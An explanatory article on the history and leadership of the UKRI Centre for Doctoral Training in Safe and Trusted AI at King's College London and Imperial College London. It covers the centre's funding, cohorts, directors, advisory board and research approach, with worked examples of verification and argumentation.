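# Who has led the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI

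## What the centre is and how it is run

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI CDT) is a PhD programme in London that trains researchers in methods for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. King's College London leads the centre, with Imperial College London as its partner. Its public funding comes from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The five yearly groups of students in the original plan started between 2019 and 2023.

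A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) differs from an ordinary British PhD mainly by training students in groups. It admits a group, called a cohort, each year and trains its members together while each works on a thesis. In an ordinary PhD, a student joins a supervisor to work on a single project, and any peers come from the research group. *PhD programme* divides the shared training at the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI into technical skills, responsible research and transferable skills. Students also do a group project and a hackathon with companies, and go on a retreat every year. The cohort that arrived in 2020 began with equality training, a five-part series on the centre's technical methods and an introduction to the group project, followed in the second semester by a journal club and training in responsible research.

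### Money, student numbers and the end date

UKRI announced the centre on 21 February 2019 as part of a £100 million investment in AI across the UK. King's College London described the plan the same day in *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019). The centre would be based in the university's Department of Informatics and take about 65 students in five cohorts over five years, starting that September. Each student would have four years to finish.

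The centre was one of 16, at 14 universities, funded under the same investment, according to UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence*. UKRI expected the 16 centres to train around 1,000 students over eight years. Outside partners added £78 million and the universities £23 million.

It is unclear how much of this went to the STAI CDT, because UKRI gives no sum for each centre in that list. Imperial won a second centre in the same round, for AI in healthcare. Brogan's *Imperial to train more leaders in artificial intelligence thanks to UKRI funding* puts UKRI's contribution to that centre at £7.1 million but gives no figure for the one Imperial shares with King's. An equal split of £100 million among 16 centres would be £6.25 million each, so an award of about that size is plausible, though this is only an estimate. The grant's reference is probably EP/S023356/1, but the reference, the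 exact sum and the names of the investigators on the grant are unconfirmed. The centre also reports more than £1 million in commitments from industry.

The number of places the centre advertised varied in its early years. At the start of 2019 it advertised up to 15 a year for five years in *Multiple PhD Position in Safe and Trusted AI*, a notice on the website of the ILLC, the University of Amsterdam's logic institute. By October the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI (2019) was promising at least 12 a year for the next four years. Meroño Peñuela (2021) advertised 12 places for entry in 2022. Spreading 65 students evenly over five years would have meant 13 a year.

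Actual intakes are on record for three of the five years and total 45 students. The second cohort had 11 (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2020), the fourth had 14 (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2022) and the fifth had 20 (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2023). The sizes of the 2019 and 2021 cohorts do not appear to be public, but the 2019 cohort had at least three members, since SAIL's *Three new PhD students join the group!* (2019) names three who joined that research group at Imperial.

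A better estimate comes from a retreat in July 2023, where the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI counted 41 students. Four cohorts had started by then. No more than 25 of the students can have come from the 2020 and 2022 intakes, so at least 16 came from 2019 and 2021, and the five cohorts together had 61 members or more. The estimate does not hold if some of the 41 were "aligned" students whom the centre had left out of its cohort figures. The centre explains in *Apply Now* that aligned students join the training and the cohort but get their funding elsewhere. With that reservation, the centre seems to have come close to its target of 65, helped by a final intake of 20. It did not explain the increase or say how many of the 20 were aligned.

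Students who started in October 2023 with four years of funding should finish around September 2027, which fits UKRI's figure of eight years, counted from 2019. Some will probably submit their theses later, and aligned students can finish well after that date. The centre advertised one four-year aligned place at King's starting in June 2025, which would end in mid-2029. The Mapping the Arts and Humanities directory entry *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI)*, last modified in October 2026, still lists the centre as active.

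### "Safe", "trusted" and the choice of symbolic AI

When King's College London announced the award, it defined an AI system as safe if someone can give some assurance about its behaviour, and as trusted if people can have confidence in its decisions and in the reasons for them. Its December 2019 leaflet, *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI*, tightened the wording. It defined safety as assurance about the correctness of a system's behaviour, and trust as the confidence "the average user" can have in the system and its decision making.

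The centre has since replaced "trusted" with "trustworthy". On its home page, *Training the next generation of experts in methods of safe and trusted AI*, it calls a system "trustworthy" if the average user can have "well-placed confidence" in it. This changes the meaning, because people can place confidence in a system that does not deserve it. A fluent chatbot that is often wrong could meet the 2019 definition but fail the later one. A King's College London departmental page still uses the older wording, and "trusted" remains in the centre's name.

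The 2019 leaflet also describes the problem the centre set out to solve. Systems in areas such as autonomous vehicles and image recognition may be unsafe because nobody can give assurance about what they will do. Even accurate systems often make decisions without explaining them, carry bias from their data, or work in ways their own engineers cannot understand.

The centre chose to tackle this with symbolic AI, which its early documents call "model-based AI". A symbolic system holds its knowledge as explicit statements or models that a person can read, such as a list of the actions open to a robot with the conditions and effects of each. A neural network holds what it has learned in numerical weights, which people can't simply read as rules. An explicit model lets researchers verify a system by proving that no permitted sequence of actions leads to a forbidden state. Such a proof covers the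 model, so it protects people only as far as the model matches the world. Researchers can also trace a decision back to the statements that produced it and explain it to the user. The centre relies on verification for safety and on explanation for trust.

This choice shaped the leadership. In 2019 King's named six core research areas:

- verification and testing;
- logic;
- planning, which works out sequences of actions that achieve a goal;
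- argumentation and dialogue, which supports explanation and joint decisions between people and machines;
- norms and provenance, meaning rules of conduct for systems and the tracking of where data came from;
- human-oriented AI.

King's and Imperial based their case for the centre on their standing in these fields, and the academics they put in charge came from the same area of AI research.

Students have worked on a wider range of topics. Patrick Henriksen, the centre's first graduate and one of the three who joined SAIL in 2019, wrote a thesis on the verification, training and repair of neural networks. The thesis applies a method from symbolic AI to the systems that are hardest to interpret. In 2025, Shahin Honarvar, another student, presented a method for testing language models that write code.

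### The leadership team

Academics run the centre as Director, Deputy Director and Co-Directors. In October 2019 the centre's recruitment notice listed a "Director Team" of seven, including five Co-Directors. Four of the seven, including the Director, were from King's, and three, including the Deputy Director, were from Imperial. Michael Luck was the first Director. Elizabeth Black, also of King's, led the centre according to the list that UKRI last updated in April 2024.

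The centre now uses the name "leadership team". According to the *People* page on its website in June 2026, the team oversees research, student training, partnerships, research culture and environment. The page does not describe how the members divide this work. Brogan called Alessio Lomuscio, the first Deputy Director, the "Imperial lead", so the role probably includes responsibility for Imperial's share of the programme as well as ranking second to the Director.

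The centre's students register at King's College London or Imperial College London, depending on where their main supervisor works, and can use resources and training at both. Most King's students belong to the Department of Informatics, and most Imperial students belong to the Department of Computing.

### The Centre Office and the students' voice

A professional staff, the Centre Office, supports the academics. In April 2026 the centre listed four people in this office, three of them at King's. Catherine Robinson runs the centre's overall administration and management. Amir Kayani, the Senior External Engagement Manager, connects students' research with outside organisations. Katie Knutson works part-time on communications and relations with external partners. At Imperial, Catherine Edlin Bellamy handles local administration and management. The day-to-day running of the centre is therefore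 concentrated at King's even more than the original Director Team was.

The centre has committed to using student feedback to evaluate and develop its activities, but it does not describe a formal route for students to reach the directors. Students have some contact with staff through the programme. In 2020 the centre told new students that its staff would work with them as directors, supervisors and mentors, and members of what it called its "management team" joined the 41 students at the 2023 retreat.

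There is also a committee on which students sit. In a press release about three PhD students, King's College London (2024) described one of them, Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli, as a representative on the "STAI Equality, Diversity & Inclusion committee". Its other members, its powers and its line to the leadership team do not appear to be public. Its subject, at least, is one on which the leadership team has set out what it wants. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI publishes five objectives for equality, diversity and inclusion:

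- to encourage a diverse population of students;
- to give all staff and students an inclusive place to work, learn and do research;
- to make sure that no protected or other personal characteristic puts a student or staff member at a disadvantage;
- to build equality, diversity and inclusion into the workings of the centre;
- to look for good practice, share it and promote it.

These aims have no targets or dates, so an outsider cannot measure progress against them. The centre says it most wants applications from women, disabled people, and Black, Asian and minority ethnic candidates, groups it describes as under-represented in the sector.

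### The Advisory Board

The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI has an Advisory Board outside its chain of management, with nine listed members. The centre describes them as independent experts who give strategic guidance on its direction and development. They also help it spot opportunities and form partnerships. The description does not mention any power to appoint or overrule a Director.

| Member | Position as the centre lists it |
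|---|---|
| Tim Norman | Professor at the University of Southampton; Director of the UKRI MINDS CDT |
| Marina Jirotka | Oxford University |
| Anthony Hunter | University College London |
| Karl Hoods | Chief information officer at BEIS |
| Toby Walsh | Scientia Professor of AI at UNSW, in Sydney |
| David W. Aha | Naval Research Laboratory, in the United States |
| Ben Murton | Head of Researcher Development at the Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI |
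| Birna van Riemsdijk | Winner of a Dutch ICT research award in 2014; no employer given |
| Jeremy Bradley | Independent |

The list is out of date in at least one place. The government closed BEIS, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, in February 2023 and split its work among new departments. The entry for Hoods must therefore describe an earlier board, and the page does not show who has joined or left since. Norman's position has outside support because UKRI named him in April 2024 as head of the Southampton centre, which trains students in machine intelligence for nano-electronic devices. The other affiliations come only from the centre's own undated list.

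The board is independent in that none of its listed members works for King's or Imperial. Norman has direct experience of running such a centre, since he leads one that UKRI funded from the same £100 million. Hoods and Aha come from government bodies. No member is listed as working for a company, which is a little surprising given how heavily the programme involves industry in its training. Companies still have influence, because the centre's industrial partners had a say in designing that training.

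Neither the leadership team nor the Advisory Board seems to have published terms of reference or records of its meetings, and there is no public sign of a separate steering or management committee. It is therefore unclear how often the board meets, how long a Director serves and who chooses the next one.

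## The founding team, 2018 to 2023

Michael Luck was Director and Alessio Lomuscio was Deputy Director from the centre's start until April 2023. The centre dates its start to 2018 (STAI CDT, 2023), but UKRI announced the award in February 2019, so the earlier date probably refers to the application that King's and Imperial were then preparing.

### Michael Luck, founding Director

When the centre opened, Luck was also Executive Dean of the Faculty of Natural and Mathematical Sciences at King's, a post he held from 2013 to 2020. Before that he headed the Department of Informatics, where the centre is based, for two years, according to King's College London's *Professor Michael Luck elected fellow of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Running the host faculty probably helped him get staff and space for the centre, but it must also have limited the time he could give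 it.

Luck researches software agents. An agent is a program that pursues a goal by deciding for itself what to do next, and a multi-agent system is a group of agents that have to deal with one another. One agent might book deliveries for a shop, for example, while another sells space in a haulier's lorries. Luck explained the appeal in *Understanding multi-agent systems in five minutes*, a blog post by ContactEngine, a company he advised: "What we really want today are computers that work with other computers."

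Software agents with different owners can't assume that the others will behave well. Luck has worked on several responses, including norms of conduct and the use of reputation to help an agent choose its partners. In *Professor Michael Luck*, King's College London also lists formal models of agents and industrial applications among his subjects, and credits him with over 300 articles and twelve books. "Trust" in this research often means one program's reliance on another, whereas the centre sought ordinary users' confidence in an AI system.

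He also had long experience of organising other people's research, having directed AgentLink II, a European network for agent research, and co-founded EUMAS, a European series of workshops on multi-agent systems. Jazon Szabo, a student in the centre's first cohort, presented a paper on norms and human values at EUMAS in September 2020.

When King's College London announced the award in 2019, Luck called the centre a "major new strategic initiative". He wanted it to "make a genuine and lasting impact in safe and trusted AI", train several cohorts of researchers and support British industry.

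In July 2020 the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) elected Luck a fellow. Fellows can make up at most 3% of the membership of EurAI's member societies (King's College London, *Michael Elected EurAI Fellow*, 2020). He said the honour belonged as much to his collaborators and students as to him. The fellowship recognises sustained contributions to AI in Europe, so it reflects his earlier career far more than his work at the centre, which had not yet finished its first year.

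Sources give different dates for the end of Luck's directorship. His King's College London profile dates it from 2019 to 2022, but the STAI CDT announced on 12 April 2023 that he "is stepping down". The announcement is the better evidence because the centre published it at the time of the change and named his successor in it. Luck became director of King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2022, so he may have handed over some of the work before April 2023, but there is no record of an earlier handover.

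### Alessio Lomuscio and formal verification

Lomuscio is Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence at Imperial. He works on formal verification, the mathematical proofs the centre relies on for safety. His King's College London profile page, *Professor Alessio Lomuscio*, still gives his old title of Deputy Director. It lists his current topics as the verification of autonomous systems built with machine learning, swarms of robots, and multi-agent systems more generally. His work on swarms is "parameterised", meaning that the proof leaves the number of robots open, so a single proof can cover both a swarm of ten and a swarm of ten thousand.

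Imperial's AI researchers disagree about how to deal with systems whose inner workings nobody can see. Imperial College London's *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with* describes some who want to replace today's neural networks with very different designs and others who try to understand and verify the existing ones. Lomuscio takes the verification approach in his work on machine learning.

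A very small network is enough to show how such a proof works. Suppose the network turns a sensor reading *x* into a speed *y*, using two internal units that can never go below zero:

- first unit = max(0, 2*x* − 1)
- second unit = max(0, 1 − *x*)
- *y* = first unit + second unit

*y* must not exceed 1.5 for any reading from 0 to 1. Testing cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many possible readings, so a verifier calculates with the whole range at once. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so *y* can be at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement because it allows for both units reaching 1 together, which no single reading can cause.

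The verifier therefore splits the range at 0.5. For readings up to 0.5, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 1, so *y* is at most 1. For readings from 0.5 up, the first unit is at most 1 and the second at most 0.5, so *y* is at most 1.5. The requirement holds for every reading in the range.

Such a proof gives the assurance the centre wants from a safe system, but only for the range and limit that somebody chose to check. It is also much harder to get for a large network, where the number of splits can grow exponentially. Students at the centre have worked on this difficulty. Patrick Henriksen wrote a paper with Lomuscio that the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence accepted in 2020. The centre reported that in 2023 Benedikt Brückner, from the 2021 cohort, presented a method that combines splitting with tighter bounds.

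### The five founding Co-Directors

Francesca Toni and Fariba Sadri came from Imperial, and Elizabeth Black, Natalia Criado and Daniele Magazzeni came from King's. Of the five, the centre has published individual duties only for Black.

**Francesca Toni** leads Imperial's Computational Logic and Argumentation Group. Computational argumentation gives a program a way to weigh claims that conflict and to show how it reached its answer. Consider a bank's system that has to decide on a loan and holds three claims:

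- A: approve the loan, because the applicant has a steady income;
- B: the income is not reason enough, because the applicant missed two payments last year;
- C: the applicant did not miss them, because the bank recorded them wrongly.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Under the usual rule, a claim stands if every claim that attacks it has fallen, and it falls if a claim that stands attacks it. Nothing attacks C, so C stands and B falls. B was the only claim attacking A, so A stands and the system approves the loan.

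The same steps explain the decision to the customer or to a bank employee, who can challenge any of them. If someone shows that the bank's records were right after all, C is defeated, B is accepted again and the system withdraws its approval. Argumentation serves the centre's second aim, trust, by giving people reasons they can inspect. However, the method does not check whether C is true, and if a neural network made the decision and somebody added the arguments afterwards, the arguments may not match how the network reached it.

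In 2020 Toni took up a research chair in this field, funded jointly by J.P. Morgan and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The bank works with her on explanations that users can question, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Francesca Toni*. The STAI CDT announced the appointment that September as one of four new five-year chairs. She was still a Co-Director then.

**Elizabeth Black** also studies argument, but concentrates on dialogue, in which participants exchange arguments in turn. King's College London lists healthcare and support for human decision-making as applications of this work. As Co-Director, she was particularly responsible for the equality, diversity and inclusion strategy and for the training programme, which was a large job because the cohorts share so much training. In 2021 she also joined the advisory group of the Energy Digitalisation Taskforce, a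 government body, to advise on how AI could help the UK reach its climate targets.

**Natalia Criado** is an expert in norms for multi-agent systems and also applies AI to cyber security and privacy, according to REPHRAIN, a research centre on online harms. A norm is a rule that an agent can break, usually at some cost, unlike a hard limit in its code. For example, a delivery robot might have a norm to keep off the grass but cross it to avoid a child. Norms matter for safety because a verifier needs some rule to check behaviour against, and for trust because people find it easier to rely on a machine when they know which rules it is supposed to follow. Criado also gave a talk for IIIA, a Spanish AI research institute, on the centre's vision, programme and research areas.

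**Daniele Magazzeni** worked on planning. If a planner's model of the available actions is right, the plan is correct from the outset and doesn't need testing.

Magazzeni was using much of the centre's vocabulary before it was funded. In October 2018 he gave a talk in Brescia, *Model-Based Artificial Intelligence for Safe and Trusted Human-Autonomy Teaming*, which used offshore drilling and satellite scheduling as examples. He was then director of the Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub at King's, whose fields included planning, verification, argumentation and provenance. All four were among the centre's core research areas four months after the talk. Part of the plan for the centre seems to have grown out of work that King's had already brought together.

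**Fariba Sadri** works on computational logic, the use of formal logic to represent knowledge and draw conclusions from it. Researchers in verification, planning and argumentation depend on such logic to state their models precisely. Sadri's work for the centre is not on public record.

Together, the seven founders covered most of the six research areas that King's had announced. The exception is human-oriented AI, which none of them seems to have had as a main field, although Magazzeni's interest in teams of people and machines comes close, as does Toni's in explanations that users can question.

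### Changes to the team before the handover

Two of the Co-Directors, Magazzeni and Sadri, left within about a year. Both were on the centre's list of 28 October 2019, but neither is on the list in *At least 12 PhD studentships available*, which Toni (2020) sent to a mailing list for AI researchers the following October. Odinaldo Rodrigues of King's and Francesco Belardinelli of Imperial had joined by then. Each university had lost one Co-Director and gained one, so the team still had four members from King's and three from Imperial.

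Rodrigues works on knowledge representation, common-sense reasoning and argumentation, and edits two logic journals. The King's College London page *Dr Odinaldo Rodrigues* still describes him as a Co-Director, while the centre's website lists him as a former one. The website is more likely to be right, since it lists the current and previous teams together.

Belardinelli leads a laboratory at Imperial that applies formal methods to AI, so his field is close to Lomuscio's. According to his speaker's biography for *Designing and Developing Verifiably Safe AI Agents*, he became a director of the centre in 2019. He was not on the list at the end of that October, so if the date is exact, he must have joined in November or December.

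Alessandra Russo, Professor in Applied Computational Logic at Imperial, became a Co-Director in 2021. She was responsible for admissions at Imperial and for the centre's relations with its partners, while Black was responsible for training. At that point, neither held one of the two top posts.

| Person | University | Post before the handover | What is known of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Luck | King's | Director | 2019 to April 2023 |
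| Alessio Lomuscio | Imperial | Deputy Director | 2019 to April 2023 |
| Elizabeth Black | King's | Co-Director | 2019 to April 2023, then Director |
| Francesca Toni | Imperial | Co-Director | From 2019; left between October 2020 and June 2026 |
| Natalia Criado | King's | Co-Director | From 2019; left between October 2020 and June 2026 |
| Daniele Magazzeni | King's | Co-Director | From 2019; left by October 2020 |
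| Fariba Sadri | Imperial | Co-Director | From 2019; left by October 2020 |
| Odinaldo Rodrigues | King's | Co-Director | Joined by October 2020; left by June 2026 |
| Francesco Belardinelli | Imperial | Co-Director | Joined by October 2020; still on the team in July 2026 |
| Alessandra Russo | Imperial | Co-Director | 2021 to April 2023, then Deputy Director |

The centre has given no exact date or reason for any of the five Co-Directors' departures. Magazzeni probably left to join J.P. Morgan. He is now a managing director there, heading its centre for explainable AI, and only a visiting professor at King's, according to Arena International's *Dr Daniele Magazzeni*. The profile does not date his move to the bank, but a move in 2019 or 2020 would account for his departure.

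There is even less evidence for the others. Toni may have given up the role because of her research chair, and Russo, also from Imperial, may have replaced her in 2021. Both suggestions fit the dates, but no direct evidence supports either. No reason is public for Sadri, Criado or Rodrigues.

### Running the centre during the pandemic

The first cohort was still in its first year when Covid-19 closed the universities. By 27 April 2020 the centre had moved its training online, including supervision, the journal club, research seminars and the group project. It also held virtual coffee breaks. The centre called this shared side of doctoral research "essential" in *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI moves online!* (STAI CDT, 2020) and promised it to the next cohort from their first day. That cohort's induction in October 2020 was also online, and the Director Team joined the students for a social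 event.

The group project had begun in person. Every first-year student has to take part in one, investigating how model-based AI could make part of a partner's operations safer or more trustworthy. The first partner was Royal Mail. When a motorway closes, an automatic system suggests new routes, and the students investigated how AI and telemetry data could make those suggestions more trustworthy. Royal Mail staff came to King's to explain the problem, and the students visited delivery offices in Camden.

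After the restrictions began, the students finished the work remotely and presented their proposals to Royal Mail. Chris Hampson of King's, who was not one of the directors, coordinated the project. Alexander Green, a senior data scientist at Royal Mail, told the STAI CDT (2020) that the students had done original research that the company would not have had time to do. This praise came from a partner and appeared in the centre's own news, and there is no public sign of whether Royal Mail used any of the proposals. Still, the project shows that the centre acted early on Luck's aim of supporting industry.

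In July 2020 the centre held its first annual retreat, also online, although it had planned a residential one. The students gave talks on their research over two afternoons. In a consultation on a separate morning, students, directors and the Centre Office reviewed the first year and discussed the second (STAI CDT, 2020). The centre did not publish what the students asked for or what it changed as a result.

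Belardinelli organised a summer school for the centre, again online, from 12 to 14 July 2021. The centre invited some research students from elsewhere, including Oliver Miles of the Horizon Centre for Doctoral Training. In *Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence 2021*, Miles (2021) recalled that academics gave the tutorials and experts from BT ran a session on uses of AI in industry.

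## The 2023 handover and the leadership since

On 12 April 2023 the STAI CDT announced that Elizabeth Black of King's would succeed Michael Luck as Director and that, at the same time, Alessandra Russo of Imperial would succeed Alessio Lomuscio as Deputy Director. Luck was leaving King's later that year to become Deputy Vice-Chancellor and Provost of the University of Sussex. The announcement does not explain why Lomuscio stepped down. He may have wanted to concentrate on the Royal Academy of Engineering research chair he held at the time, but that is a guess.

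The centre expected both men to keep supporting its work but did not say how. Luck said he was "delighted to be handing the baton of Director to Liz". The directorship stayed at King's and the deputy's post at Imperial, and both successors were already Co-Directors. The centre did not say who chose them or whether anyone else was considered.

### Elizabeth Black as Director

Black was a Reader, the rank below professor, when she took over. By July 2026 she was Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Deputy Director of the graduate school for her part of King's, according to the STAI CDT's *Professor Elizabeth Black*.

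Her research on argument dialogue can help people challenge decisions made by AI. For example, a doctor might ask why a program recommended a drug. The program answers that the patient has high blood pressure, which the drug lowers. The doctor replies that the patient had kidney trouble last year, which is missing from the records. The program has a rule that the drug can harm weak kidneys, so it withdraws the recommendation. The exchange combines the doctor's knowledge of the patient with a rule the doctor may not have known, but it would fail if the doctor didn't think to mention the kidney trouble.

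Black won King's Supervisory Excellence Award in November 2023, first for her faculty and then for the whole university, according to the STAI CDT. The Alan Turing Institute made her a Turing Fellow, probably in early 2024. The supervision award is better evidence of her fitness to run a PhD programme, since it rewards work with doctoral students. In 2024 she joined a project on "participatory" harm auditing, which aims to help regulators and AI users make the technology safer.

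### Her case for trustworthy AI

In *Reimagining AI Futures*, Black calls an AI system safe if there are formal, technical guarantees that it will behave as intended and break none of its safety constraints. To be trusted, it must also be able to explain its decisions to people of all backgrounds. People should know when AI is deciding something about them, such as whether they get a mortgage.

Her idea of trust is broader than the centre's definition because it includes confidence that a system will be good for society and will not make inequality worse. A proof about a program cannot establish that on its own. For example, a mortgage system could follow all of its bank's rules and still shut out most of a neighbourhood because the rules were unfair. She therefore wants the centre's students to learn about people and society as well as methods.

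Her technical proposal is to combine symbolic AI with data-driven AI, which learns patterns from large amounts of data. A simple hybrid might join a language model to a knowledge graph, a store of facts written as linked statements such as "penicillin treats strep throat". The language model drafts an answer, and a symbolic reasoner checks each claim against the graph. The reasoner rejects any claim that contradicts the graph and can show which statement conflicts with it. If the graph contains nothing about a claim, the system must either let the claim through unchecked or refuse it and become much less useful.

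She describes data-driven systems as usually "black-box", meaning that people can't tell how they reach decisions or verify what they will do. The claim about verification is too strong as a general rule, because Lomuscio and his student Patrick Henriksen have worked on verifying neural networks. It is fairer for large language models, which are far bigger than the networks such methods usually handle and whose correct behaviour is hard to specify. She also suggests that hybrids could save energy by needing less training on large datasets. That depends on the design, because adding a reasoner to an existing language model saves none of the energy used to train it.

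### What the work on large models adds

Recent work by the directors and their students supports Black's call for explanations and hybrids better than her demand for formal guarantees. Most of the work on language models measures how they behave. Shahin Honarvar's 2025 method for code-writing models is a form of testing, not proof. Shuyin Ouyang, another student, co-wrote a study of ChatGPT's non-determinism, its tendency to give different answers to the same request. Non-determinism makes even testing harder, because a model that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

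Co-Director Martim Brandão and A. Wu evaluated how well safety alignment carries over between English and Italian in a February 2026 paper, which King's College London lists on Brandão's profile. Safety alignment means training a model to behave safely, for example by refusing dangerous requests. Tests in English alone would not show whether a model also behaves safely in Italian.

Of the directors, Russo comes closest to Black's first demand. Imperial College London's page *Professor Alessandra Russo* includes "provable guarantees over the performance of frontier AI" in her research, but gives no example of one. Francis Rhys Ward, who finished his PhD at Imperial in 2025, took a different formal approach in his thesis on defining and evaluating deception in AI agents. A precise definition helps a tester decide whether a false answer was a deception or a mistake, but it cannot guarantee that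 an agent will be honest.

The work on explanation is more varied. In 2025 Matt Barker presented a paper on translating the plans of a "world model" into natural language. A world model is a network's learned representation of what will happen next, and it normally exists only as numbers that users can't interpret. A translation is useful if it is faithful to those numbers, but this is hard to check because people can't read the numbers themselves. Lennart Wachowiak has asked people when they want an explanation from a robot at all, which matters given Black's standard of explanations for everyone.

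The centre has also taken up hybrid systems of the sort Black recommends. A 2024 PhD project under Co-Director Albert Meroño Peñuela, which the centre advertised as *Safe and trusted AI text generation with a knowledge graph reasoner*, aimed to combine such a reasoner with large language models, though the project description is evidence only of intent.

Meroño Peñuela also leads RAI4KG, a workshop on the responsible use of generative AI in building knowledge graphs. According to Circle U., a European alliance of universities, skilled engineers and subject experts used to build these graphs, but language models increasingly do so, which raises concerns about accuracy. If a language model puts a false statement into the graph, a reasoner that relies on the graph can accept that statement when a model later repeats it, so the hybrid is safer only if someone checks the graph independently.

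The centre's events have moved in the same direction. Its summer school at Imperial in July 2025 drew over 60 people and included sessions on large language models, one of them about using these models to judge other models' answers (STAI CDT). In April 2026 it held a three-day workshop on AI safety in the communications sector. Yet in July 2026 the home page, STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts*, still described the centre's focus as symbolic AI.

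### The present team

The leadership team had six members in July 2026, according to the STAI CDT. Four were from King's and two from Imperial, which had three in 2019. Russo and Francesco Belardinelli, also of Imperial, have swapped posts since the handover.

| Person | University | Post | Date of the latest source for the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Black | King's | Director | July 2026 |
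| Francesco Belardinelli | Imperial | Deputy Director | November 2026 |
| Alessandra Russo | Imperial | Co-Director | June 2026 |
| Caitlin Bentley | King's | Co-Director | July 2026 |
| Martim Brandão | King's | Co-Director | November 2026 |
| Albert Meroño Peñuela | King's | Co-Director | April 2026 |

Russo and Belardinelli exchanged titles between March 2024 and June 2026. Russo was still Deputy Director when the STAI CDT collected its members' views on the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Belardinelli still called himself co-director on his personal page, *Dr Francesco Belardinelli*, last updated on 19 March 2024. By June 2026 the STAI CDT's page *Professor Alessandra Russo* listed her as co-director, and in August its page *Dr Francesco Belardinelli* listed him as Deputy Director.

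Russo most likely handed over the deputy's post in the summer of 2024. She became head of Imperial's Department of Computing on 1 July 2024 for a one-year term, according to Imperial College London's *Head of the Department of Computing*. Running a department would be a good reason to step down as deputy, although the centre has not given one. She has since left the headship but has not returned to her old role at the centre. Stefanos Zafeiriou became head of the department on 1 September 2025 for five years, according to a later notice, Imperial College London's *Head of the Department of Computing* (2025).

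Russo's Imperial profile still lists her as head of department, but Imperial College London's *Professor Stefanos Zafeiriou* lists Zafeiriou in that post, and his appointment notice confirms it. Belardinelli's old personal page is also out of date, since his laboratory's site at Imperial College London listed him as Deputy Director in November 2026.

**Francesco Belardinelli** works on logic for AI, the verification of multi-agent systems and safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, with rewards for good results, and some of the errors may be dangerous. For example, a program learning to heat a greenhouse, rewarded for fast growth and left alone, might kill some seedlings before it learns that full heat is fatal to them.

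One remedy is a "shield", a second program that estimates the risk of each action before the learner takes it. If full heat has a 4% chance of pushing the greenhouse above the safe temperature within an hour, and the grower accepts at most 1%, the shield substitutes a lower setting. Alexander Goodall, a student in Belardinelli's laboratory, presented an approximate version of this method in 2023. His project also covers learning the model behind the shield's estimates, so that an expert doesn't have to write it by hand. However, a shield with a badly learned model will let dangerous actions through.

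**Alessandra Russo** works on symbolic machine learning, in which a system learns readable rules from examples. A building's door records might show that a staff badge worked at noon but failed at midnight, while a guard's badge worked at midnight. From these, the system could learn the rule "open for staff by day and for guards at any time". A manager could read the rule and notice that it omits the fire brigade, which would be very hard to see in a neural network's weights.

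Her group has built several such systems. The most recent, ILASP, led to a company, which she advises, that develops AI for safety and critical decisions. Since 2018 she has worked on "neuro-symbolic" systems, in which a neural network turns raw data such as images into symbols and the system applies its rules to them. This work is close to the hybrids Black calls for. At the door, a network might read the badge from a camera image. If it mistakes a visitor's badge for a guard's, the system will apply a correct rule to a false fact and let the visitor in.

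The three Co-Directors from King's have brought in more research on how AI affects people. **Martim Brandão** leads Civic and Responsible AI, a laboratory for responsible robotics and AI. He studies robots' harmful effects and algorithms for making robots fair and explainable. For a 2026 paper in the laboratory's publication list, *RAI and Robotics*, he and his colleagues compared the marketing of robots in Japanese restaurants with their effect on workers and customers. They observed the robots and analysed customer reviews and news articles. The pages *Dr Martim Brandão* (King's College London) and *Dr Martim Brandao* (STAI CDT) both list him as a Co-Director.

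**Caitlin Bentley** is a lecturer in AI education. According to King's College London's *Responsible AI UK*, she runs the skills programme of Responsible AI UK, a national research programme. King's pictured her with Yali Du, a supervisor at the centre, when it announced up to £400,000 from the government's AI Security Institute for research on how people and AI can work together safely.

**Albert Meroño Peñuela** applies knowledge graphs to music, cultural heritage and language models, according to the STAI CDT's page *Dr Albert Meroño Peñuela*. That page lists him as a Lecturer but is probably out of date, since Circle U. lists him as a Senior Lecturer.

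It is unclear when Bentley, Brandão and Meroño Peñuela became Co-Directors. All three were working with Black, Russo and Belardinelli by spring 2023, when the six formed the core of a bid for a new centre.

### The STaR-AI bid

The 2023 intake was the last in the centre's original plan, so the leadership needed new money to keep recruiting at the same scale. In March 2023 the UK government announced £117 million for doctoral centres in AI, and it repeated the figure that June in *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*. Black led a bid to set up one of these centres under the name STaR-AI, short for safe, trusted and responsible AI.

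After panel meetings on 25 and 26 April, UKRI (2023) invited 32 bidders, including Black, to submit full proposals. The meetings began 13 days after the centre announced her as Director, and she must have submitted her outline before then. Neither Luck nor Lomuscio was on her team. Black was probably already leading the planning for the centre's future while Luck was still in office, which suggests that those involved expected the handover.

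The bid team had nine members. Six were from King's: Black (the principal investigator), Bentley, Brandão, Meroño Peñuela, Paul Luff and Dan Hunter. Russo, Belardinelli and Dalal Alrajeh were from Imperial. The bid team therefore included everyone on the centre's leadership team in July 2026.

The existing centre concentrates on symbolic AI, but STaR-AI would also have taught students data-driven methods and how to combine the two. The bid still argued that symbolic AI was particularly well suited to safety and trust, and that Britain needed people trained in it because data-driven AI had become so popular.

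It also put much more emphasis on other disciplines. Students would have studied social science, law and philosophy, worked with supervisors from several fields and engaged with the public about their research. Personal training plans would have opened the centre to people without a computer science degree. The planned curriculum reflected Black's argument that technical guarantees are not enough. But a student who has to learn programming, logic and law in four years has less time for the thesis.

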